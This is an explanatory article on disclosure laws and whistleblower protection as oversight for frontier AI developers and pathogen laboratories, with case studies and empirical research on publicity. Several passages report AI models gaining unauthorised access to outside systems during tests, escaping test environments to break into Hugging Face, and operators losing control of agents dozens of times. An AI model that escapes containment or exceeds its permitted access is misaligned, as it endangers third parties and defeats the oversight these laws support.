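# Laboratory transparency and whistleblowing as ways to oversee risky research

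## Why outsiders know little about risky research, and two ways of finding out

Laboratory transparency and whistleblowing are two ways for people outside a research organisation to learn about dangers inside it. Under a transparency rule, the organisation must tell the public or the authorities certain things about its work. In whistleblowing, an insider reports a danger or an abuse, often against the employer's wishes, and whistleblower laws are meant to protect that person from punishment. Governments have used both tools for decades in industries such as mining, aviation and finance. More recently, lawmakers have begun to apply them to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

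Research counts as high-risk here if one failure could hurt a great many people who had no part in the work and the damage would be hard to undo. Developing the most capable AI models fits that description. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list among its dangers cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control, in which a system does harm without any human directly in charge of it. In mid-2025 they called the evidence for AI-enabled hacking and loss of control unclear but growing. That evidence has since grown. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection.

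Laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous is also risky research. Scientists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn which natural mutations to watch for or to prepare vaccines. In work that became public in 2011, a Dutch team and an American team produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. An infected worker could carry such a virus out of the laboratory, and outsiders could copy the method.

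### Who sees the danger first

The people best placed to spot a hazard are usually those doing the work, such as an engineer reading a model's test records or a virologist whose animals fall ill faster than expected. They are paid by an organisation that gains from continuing the research. A company may be racing a competitor to market, and a university group may need the result for its next grant. Managers who hear of a problem therefore have a reason to play it down, and outsiders learn of it only if someone is required to tell them or chooses to.

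The gap is wider in AI because companies use their strongest systems internally before anyone else can. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected that some would never be released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast such systems with released models, which users complain about, researchers probe, journalists cover and rivals examine. A model that only its maker uses gets none of this scrutiny, and it often runs with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version.

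Regulators are not much better informed. To decide whether a law covers a company's internal model, an official needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and what the company does with it. But Kwon and Casper point out that the official often has no authority to demand those facts until somebody has established that the law applies. Other fields avoid this problem by starting oversight earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear sites, and drug companies must send trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Pathogen research is closer to this pattern, since biosecurity rules govern work inside the laboratory whether or not anything leaves it, as Bommasani and colleagues note. Even so, part of the checking falls to institutional biosafety committees, which review work with genetically modified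 material and pathogens and belong to the institutions whose work they review.

Recent reporting gives some idea of how much outsiders may not see. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Readers can't verify the employees' claims or the companies' responses, because the sources are anonymous and outsiders have no access to the models.

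A gap like this can last for years. Bommasani and colleagues recall that ExxonMobil's own researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but the case shows that a firm can hold good evidence of a public danger while outsiders may have no way to find out.

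### Disclosure duties and whistleblowers

A *disclosure duty* is a legal requirement that a laboratory give specified information to the public, a regulator or an auditor. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology, but competitors and would-be attackers can also read what a laboratory publishes. A regulator can receive trade secrets and security details in confidence and may have the power to order changes, but it may lack staff who can interpret what it receives. An auditor has the expertise and examines the evidence closely, but usually cannot order changes and instead publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

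These audiences can receive different versions of the same facts. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose such a division for models that AI companies use internally. The public would learn in general terms that the models write code or generate training data. Regulators and trusted third parties would learn which parts of the training process the models touch and how much they do without human direction. The public would have to trust the regulators and third parties, who would know more.

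In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider that drawback unavoidable. Many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publication alone cannot show whether a company's claims are sound. A company can also soften or omit an unwelcome test result without readers knowing. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to verify the claims, with deep, secure access to non-public material.

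An *outside evaluator* is an independent organisation with access to a laboratory's models, staff or records to check its claims. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does this for several AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the conclusions public, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal. Without that disclosure, readers could not have known whether a conclusion had little evidence behind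 it or whether the evidence had been withheld.

A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer who reports a danger to the company's board or to a regulator is a whistleblower in this sense. *Retaliation* means dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for making a report.

Insiders can also report a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a researcher might tear a glove while handling a modified virus but not fall ill, or an AI agent might gain internet access it should not have but not use it. Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. But because there is no victim to complain and no damage for a journalist to find, outsiders learn of them only if the laboratory or someone in it discloses them.

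Disclosure laws require laboratories to report the facts that lawmakers thought to ask for, but laboratories choose how to present them. A whistleblower can reveal a fact that nobody asked for or show that an official account is false. Published accounts also help whistleblowers, because an employee can make a case more easily by pointing to a written safety promise than by describing only a sense of unease.

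### Five steps from danger to remedy

Neither transparency nor whistleblowing makes research safer by itself. Someone has to notice the danger and record or report it. The report has to reach a body with power over the laboratory, such as a regulator, a court or the company's own board, and that body has to understand the report and act on it. Then the laboratory has to change what it does.

The chain can break at the first step even in a company that is looking for problems. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed. Staff found that set in August 2026 while assembling records to share with METR. The evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months, and a request from outside helped bring it to light. The company then widened the search to about 481 million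 transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Reporting a problem is harder than noticing it. Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblower protection depends on insiders who recognise a problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their careers despite legal protection. A regulator that receives a summary without the underlying test data may then be unable to judge whether the summary is accurate. Sometimes the information does reach someone who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. This case involved fewer steps, however, because the companies had invited the testers in and could act on the findings themselves.

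*Illustration, with invented figures.* Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds 70% of the time, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The chance that all five succeed is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Roughly five dangers in six would go uncorrected, although no single step looks bad. Perfecting one step helps less than one might hope. If every witness who noticed a danger reported it, the total would rise only to 24%, because the other four steps would still fail as often as before.

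In practice, the steps are not independent. The same managers often decide how hard staff look for problems, how the person who finds one is treated and whether it is fixed, so a laboratory that is weak at one step is likely to be weak at others. Later steps also affect earlier ones. Employees who expect a regulator to ignore them have little reason to write to it, and those who have watched a colleague suffer for reporting a problem may keep quiet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is itself a warning to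 everyone still at the company. Their opinion article does not measure how many people stayed silent as a result, but the mechanism requires only that colleagues suspect retaliation, whether or not it occurred.

To see the effect of this dependence, suppose that half of all laboratories are careful, with a 95% chance of success at each step, and half are careless, with a 45% chance. The average at each step is still 70%. The whole chain now succeeds about 77% of the time in the careful laboratories, less than 2% of the time in the careless ones, and about 40% of the time overall. That is more than twice the 17% from the simple calculation, but nearly all the successes occur in the laboratories that need outside correction least. An outsider who receives no reports from a laboratory therefore cannot tell from that alone whether it is very safe or very bad at reporting.

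### How the two tools came together for AI

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies brought the case for combining the tools in AI to a wide public with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies knew a great deal about the abilities of their systems, the strength of their safeguards and the level of risk, but had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that until governments exercised effective oversight, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

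The signatories faced two obstacles. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves, which was contentious after a dispute that spring over OpenAI's terms for departing employees. Ordinary whistleblower laws also focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. Their fear of retaliation was evident in how they signed. Five of the 13 still worked at a leading AI company, and four of those five signed anonymously.

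The letter asked companies, not legislators, for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish critics through their financial stake in it;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
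- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last of these was the most contentious, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which, among other things, would have required AI developers to disclose more about their safety practices. The same month he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust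 but verify" approach, in which developers disclose more and others can test their claims. It treated whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public disclosure as parts of one system.

Bommasani and colleagues cited the open letter and built on its point that some dangerous conduct is legal. They noted that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any statute, so legislators could consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well as reports of crime. They chose not to address how to enforce such protection or how it should interact with non-disclosure agreements, which had been among the signatories' main complaints. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a state law that imposes disclosure duties on AI developers and protects some of their employees.

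## What laboratories must publish about their work

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own system. Pathogen laboratories have had publication duties for longer, but they have to publish less.

### California's SB 53

The law's demands depend on how much computing is used to train a model and on the company's revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the law, defines a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the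 duties apply only to large developers.

The law is aimed at *catastrophic risk*, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
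- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The law also does not cover a model that repeats information available in much the same form elsewhere. The harm must come from one incident, so a model that helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal a total of $1 billion would probably fall outside the definition.

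A large developer must publish a *safety framework* explaining how it assesses and manages these risks. It must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

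The state requires the company to follow whatever it has published, but does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. If a developer promises to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons and then releases one untested, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. A competitor that promises a weaker test complies as long as it runs that test.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves the design of safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can use to write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology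 that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The second document is the *transparency report*, which a developer must publish by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may put this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already issue with a new model.

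Release here means making the model available to third parties for use. A company that keeps a model to itself, or shares it only with evaluators, does not have to publish a transparency report on it. To narrow the gap, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

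SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Other provisions let companies redact certain details, require them to report the most serious incidents within 15 days, and protect some employees who report danger.

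The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is much smaller. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic transparency reports and avoid false statements.

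### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | Who is covered | What they must file or publish | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report with each release, regular summaries of internal-use risk | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
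| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of identity and ownership | The public; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats, as announced by the governor | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | The public; state emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
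| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers above 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Safety framework, and a report before each model goes on the market | EU AI Office; the public receives summaries in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it close to SB 53. The maximum penalties also fell. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the amendments,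 lists them as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while Hochul's announcement lists $1 million and $3 million.

Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. The filings give New York a list of the companies it oversees, and the companies help fund that oversight by paying a share of the department's costs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office inside the department can write further rules.

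Specialists disagree about how New York's duties compare with California's. METR, in its comparison of the laws, updated in July 2026, considers New York's required frameworks more detailed than California's. Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Rules from the new office could settle the question or make the two states' requirements differ more.

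Illinois added a check on whether companies keep their promises with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. METR describes this as an audit of procedure, in which the auditor checks whether the company wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports, but does not judge whether the models are safe. A company that operates a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement risks a further penalty of $1,000 a day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the main penalties.

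The European system begins to apply at a tenth of the computing power, and developers send most of the information to a regulator. The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

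Under the Code, a company gives its safety framework to the European AI Office. Before putting a model on the EU market, it also submits a report that describes the model's design and abilities, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. California does not require that explanation. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which the American laws leave out. But a signatory has to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so much of what European officials learn may stay hidden from the public.

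### The objection about cost and conflicting rules

Companies that build AI for a national market complain that state laws force them to satisfy several regulators at once. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, and the requirements do differ. From 2027, a developer that discovers a serious incident will have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California. It will file separate disclosure statements in two states and contribute to the costs of both regulators. From 2028, it will also pay for an audit that only Illinois requires. Preparing these filings may take staff away from testing models.

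The usual reply is that the states have copied one another closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, and describes a common state model taking shape. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois.

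SB 53 also has several provisions that hold costs down. The revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work, an existing system card can serve as the transparency report, and California's cities and counties may not add their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Illinois likewise reserves the subject to the state. A company can write one framework that meets the strictest of the three laws and publish it in all three states. The reply is strong for frameworks and transparency reports, where the requirements are nearly the same, and weaker for audits, fees and deadlines. It would weaken further if New York's new office wrote rules that California did not adopt.

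The companies' positions have shifted too. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI and Anthropic also support a federal bill that would regulate AI comprehensively, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), but Congress had not passed it as of mid-November.

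### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available measure of what AI companies tell the public. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT list specific facts a company could disclose, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model or whether it has a policy protecting whistleblowers. They score each company out of 100 and let it contest the result. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models and found an average of just under 41.

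The companies fell into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM may have less to lose than a company competing to build the most powerful model. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big American developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

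The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it dropped. Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers made the criteria for several items stricter and scored some companies for the first time. The new companies cannot fully explain the drop, because companies in both editions also lost points: Meta fell by 29, Mistral by 37, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. The stricter criteria may account for some of those losses, but in some cases a company stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 model.

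Companies revealed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They revealed more about tests of abilities and risks, though often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

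These scores cover the period just before SB 53 took effect, so they can't be used to judge whether the law has worked. Scores from a later edition may not be enough either, because much of the index covers matters that SB 53 does not address, such as training data and energy use. A company could therefore obey the law in full and still score poorly. It could also score well with inaccurate disclosures, because the researchers credit what a company reveals without inspecting its records.

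### The first complaints under SB 53

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model to which OpenAI gave a "high" cybersecurity rating under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous abilities. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

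OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

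The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Whichever reading is right, the dispute shows a difficulty with enforcing promises that companies write for themselves. A company worried about penalties has a reason to keep its promises vague, because precise ones are easier to break and harder to defend. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

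A second complaint, in September 2026, depended less on how wording was interpreted. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 that year.

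OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI never made the assessments that the newer framework promises, it appears to have broken that framework. If it made them but left them out of its reports, it appears to have broken the rule on transparency reports. Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing but cannot tell which of these happened.

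California did take OpenAI to court that autumn, though over a different matter. The state had been investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The California Attorney General announced a formal demand for information at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and the state sued on 16 November. The first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

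Much of the suit is nonetheless about disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. SB 53 does not require companies to publish such a count. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it would continue to share information with the attorney general.

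### Publication duties in pathogen research

In the United States, the broadest publication duty on laboratories that modify pathogens covers the minutes of institutional biosafety committees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, requires institutions to have these committees if they receive its money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Since 1 June 2025, institutions have had to post the approved minutes of new meetings on a public website, with private and proprietary details removed if necessary. Before then, they had to provide minutes only to people who asked for them. The NIH also publishes the names of committee members. It can suspend, limit or end funding for institutions that fail to comply.

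The minutes show which experiments a committee approved and under what precautions, but they include an accident only if somebody reported it to the committee. The duty to release minutes also depends on federal funding, so a private company that pays for its own research may not have to release any.

Executive Order 14292, which President Donald Trump signed on 5 May 2025, was supposed to expand disclosure of gain-of-function research that could make pathogens more dangerous. It gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy under which federally funded institutions would report such research. The policy was also to create a public source of information about the projects, including those the government had halted. An institution that broke the rules could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in early September 2025 with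 neither the policy nor the public source of information in place.

Governments also make declarations to one another under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. By 15 April each year, every member is supposed to send the treaty's support unit in Geneva forms covering high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and other subjects. The members introduced the system in 1986 and expanded it in 1991, hoping that openness would reduce suspicion of secret weapons work.

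In most years before 2020, fewer than half of the members filed a declaration, and the share has since risen only to about half or slightly more. Governments face no penalty for failing to file, and nobody routinely checks the declarations they submit. Some governments make their declarations public, while others share them only with fellow members. Laboratories do not file their own declarations, so what the world learns about them depends on whether their governments are willing to collect the information and pass it on.

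### The infection at Texas A&M

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University helped clean a chamber in which researchers had exposed mice to airborne *Brucella*. This bacterium causes brucellosis, a feverish illness that can last for months if untreated. The worker fell ill, and a doctor diagnosed the disease in April. *Brucella* was on the federal list of dangerous agents, so the university had to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not.

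The case came to light because of the Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that campaigned against biological weapons. Its director, Edward Hammond, used Texas's public records law to ask the university for documents about its biological research. The university reported the infection in April 2007, about a year after the diagnosis. Hammond then obtained records showing that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those results either.

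On 30 June 2007 the CDC suspended all of the university's work with listed agents. Its inspectors later found further violations, including unapproved experiments and workers who lacked permission to handle the agents. The case featured prominently in a congressional committee's hearing on high-containment laboratories that October. The university agreed in February 2008 to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty under the federal programme for dangerous agents.

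Texas A&M had already failed in its legal duty to report the accident when Hammond wrote to the university. He got information about it because the accident had left written records, the university was a public institution subject to the records law, and he kept asking. A private laboratory could have refused his request. California's Office of Emergency Services could refuse a request today for an AI company's summaries of internal risk, because SB 53 exempts them from disclosure. This kind of oversight also needs somebody with the time and money to request records, and the Sunshine Project suspended its operations in 2008 for lack of funds.

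## Whether publicity makes dangerous work safer

Lawmakers who require laboratories to publish facts about their work usually hope to inform the public, but they also expect laboratories to take more care when others can see what they do. No one has yet measured this effect on care well in AI or pathogen research. Economists have measured it in mines, factories, water utilities and hospitals, with mixed results.

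### How a published fact could change conduct

A poor safety record can cost a company money. Investors may sell its shares because they expect fines and shutdowns or dislike owning a dangerous business. Customers may buy elsewhere. Workers may quit, or demand higher pay or safer conditions. Neighbours may protest or press politicians for stricter rules, and a regulator may send inspectors. Managers who foresee any of this have a reason to fix problems before the record becomes public. Managers at other companies may fix theirs after reading about a competitor's penalty.

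Publishing figures can also improve safety even if nobody outside the organisation reads them, because somebody inside has to collect them and a senior person often has to sign them. Executives may then notice a pattern that nobody had brought to their attention.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

On 5 April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. It required mine owners that were registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to list serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. They also had to announce any imminent-danger order from inspectors within four business days. The federal mine safety agency already posted this information on its website, but mine by mine and often under the name of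 a subsidiary. The law therefore revealed almost no new information, but it made the record easier to find.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this feature to isolate the effect of publicity. Using data from 2002 to 2013, they compared how safety records changed after the law at 2,726 mines whose owners had to report and 23,533 whose owners did not, and attributed the difference to the new reports. Relative to the other mines, the mines whose owners had to report saw citations per hour of inspection fall by 11%, and injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept one off work for at least a week, fall by 13%. But their coal output per hour of work also fell by about 7%, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9% of revenue.

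After companies had to disclose serious citations in their financial reports, minor citations fell along with serious ones. This suggests that inspectors were not going easier on companies by recording serious violations as minor ones. Investors seem to have noticed the reports. A company's shares lost an average of 0.4% in the two days after it announced an imminent danger order, and about 2% after its first such announcement. Share prices had not moved detectably when these orders appeared only on the agency's website. The price evidence is statistically weaker than the evidence on citations and injuries.

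The main doubt is whether the disaster, rather than the reports, made companies more careful. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* estimates that accident rates fall by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster elsewhere in a mine's state, with no disclosure rule involved. Fear of another explosion could explain the results of Christensen and colleagues only if it affected publicly traded companies more than private ones. To test this, they looked at 2006, when another disaster led to a law covering all mines, and found that the two groups responded alike. This makes fear a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since the public mood may have been different in 2010.

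### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than 1% of the workplaces it oversees each year. In 2009 it began issuing press releases nationwide about employers with unusually large safety fines and sending them to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how other employers reacted.

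OSHA's threshold for a press release was a fine of $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. It did not announce the threshold, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. Where the threshold was $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 was therefore much like one fined $39,000, but was more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* compares what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of those fined just above and just below the threshold.

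Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit near workplaces whose fines were just above the threshold. But officials applied the rule loosely, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. The estimated effect of an actual press release is therefore

0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per visit.

The comparison workplaces averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a drop of about 73%. Accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital, which trigger an inspection, also became rarer near workplaces just above the threshold. That result is based on few accidents and is only just statistically significant.

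Johnson's published paper equates one press release with 210 additional inspections, up from at least 40 in the draft. The draft's figure excluded workplaces that no inspector visited and those more than 5 kilometres away. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how far one thinks the effect spreads, but publicity looks cheap on either figure.

Employers improved where unions were strong and did nothing where unions were weak, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study. Johnson attributes this to organised workers' ability to turn a story about a neighbouring plant into a demand on their own employer. In the draft, Johnson also considers whether managers were simply learning what inspectors look for. If so, they should have fixed mainly the kinds of violation that the press release described, but other kinds fell at least as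 much. Publicity of this sort needs newspapers as well as unions, and the Association warns in its summary that the decline of both could weaken it.

### Water reports sent to customers

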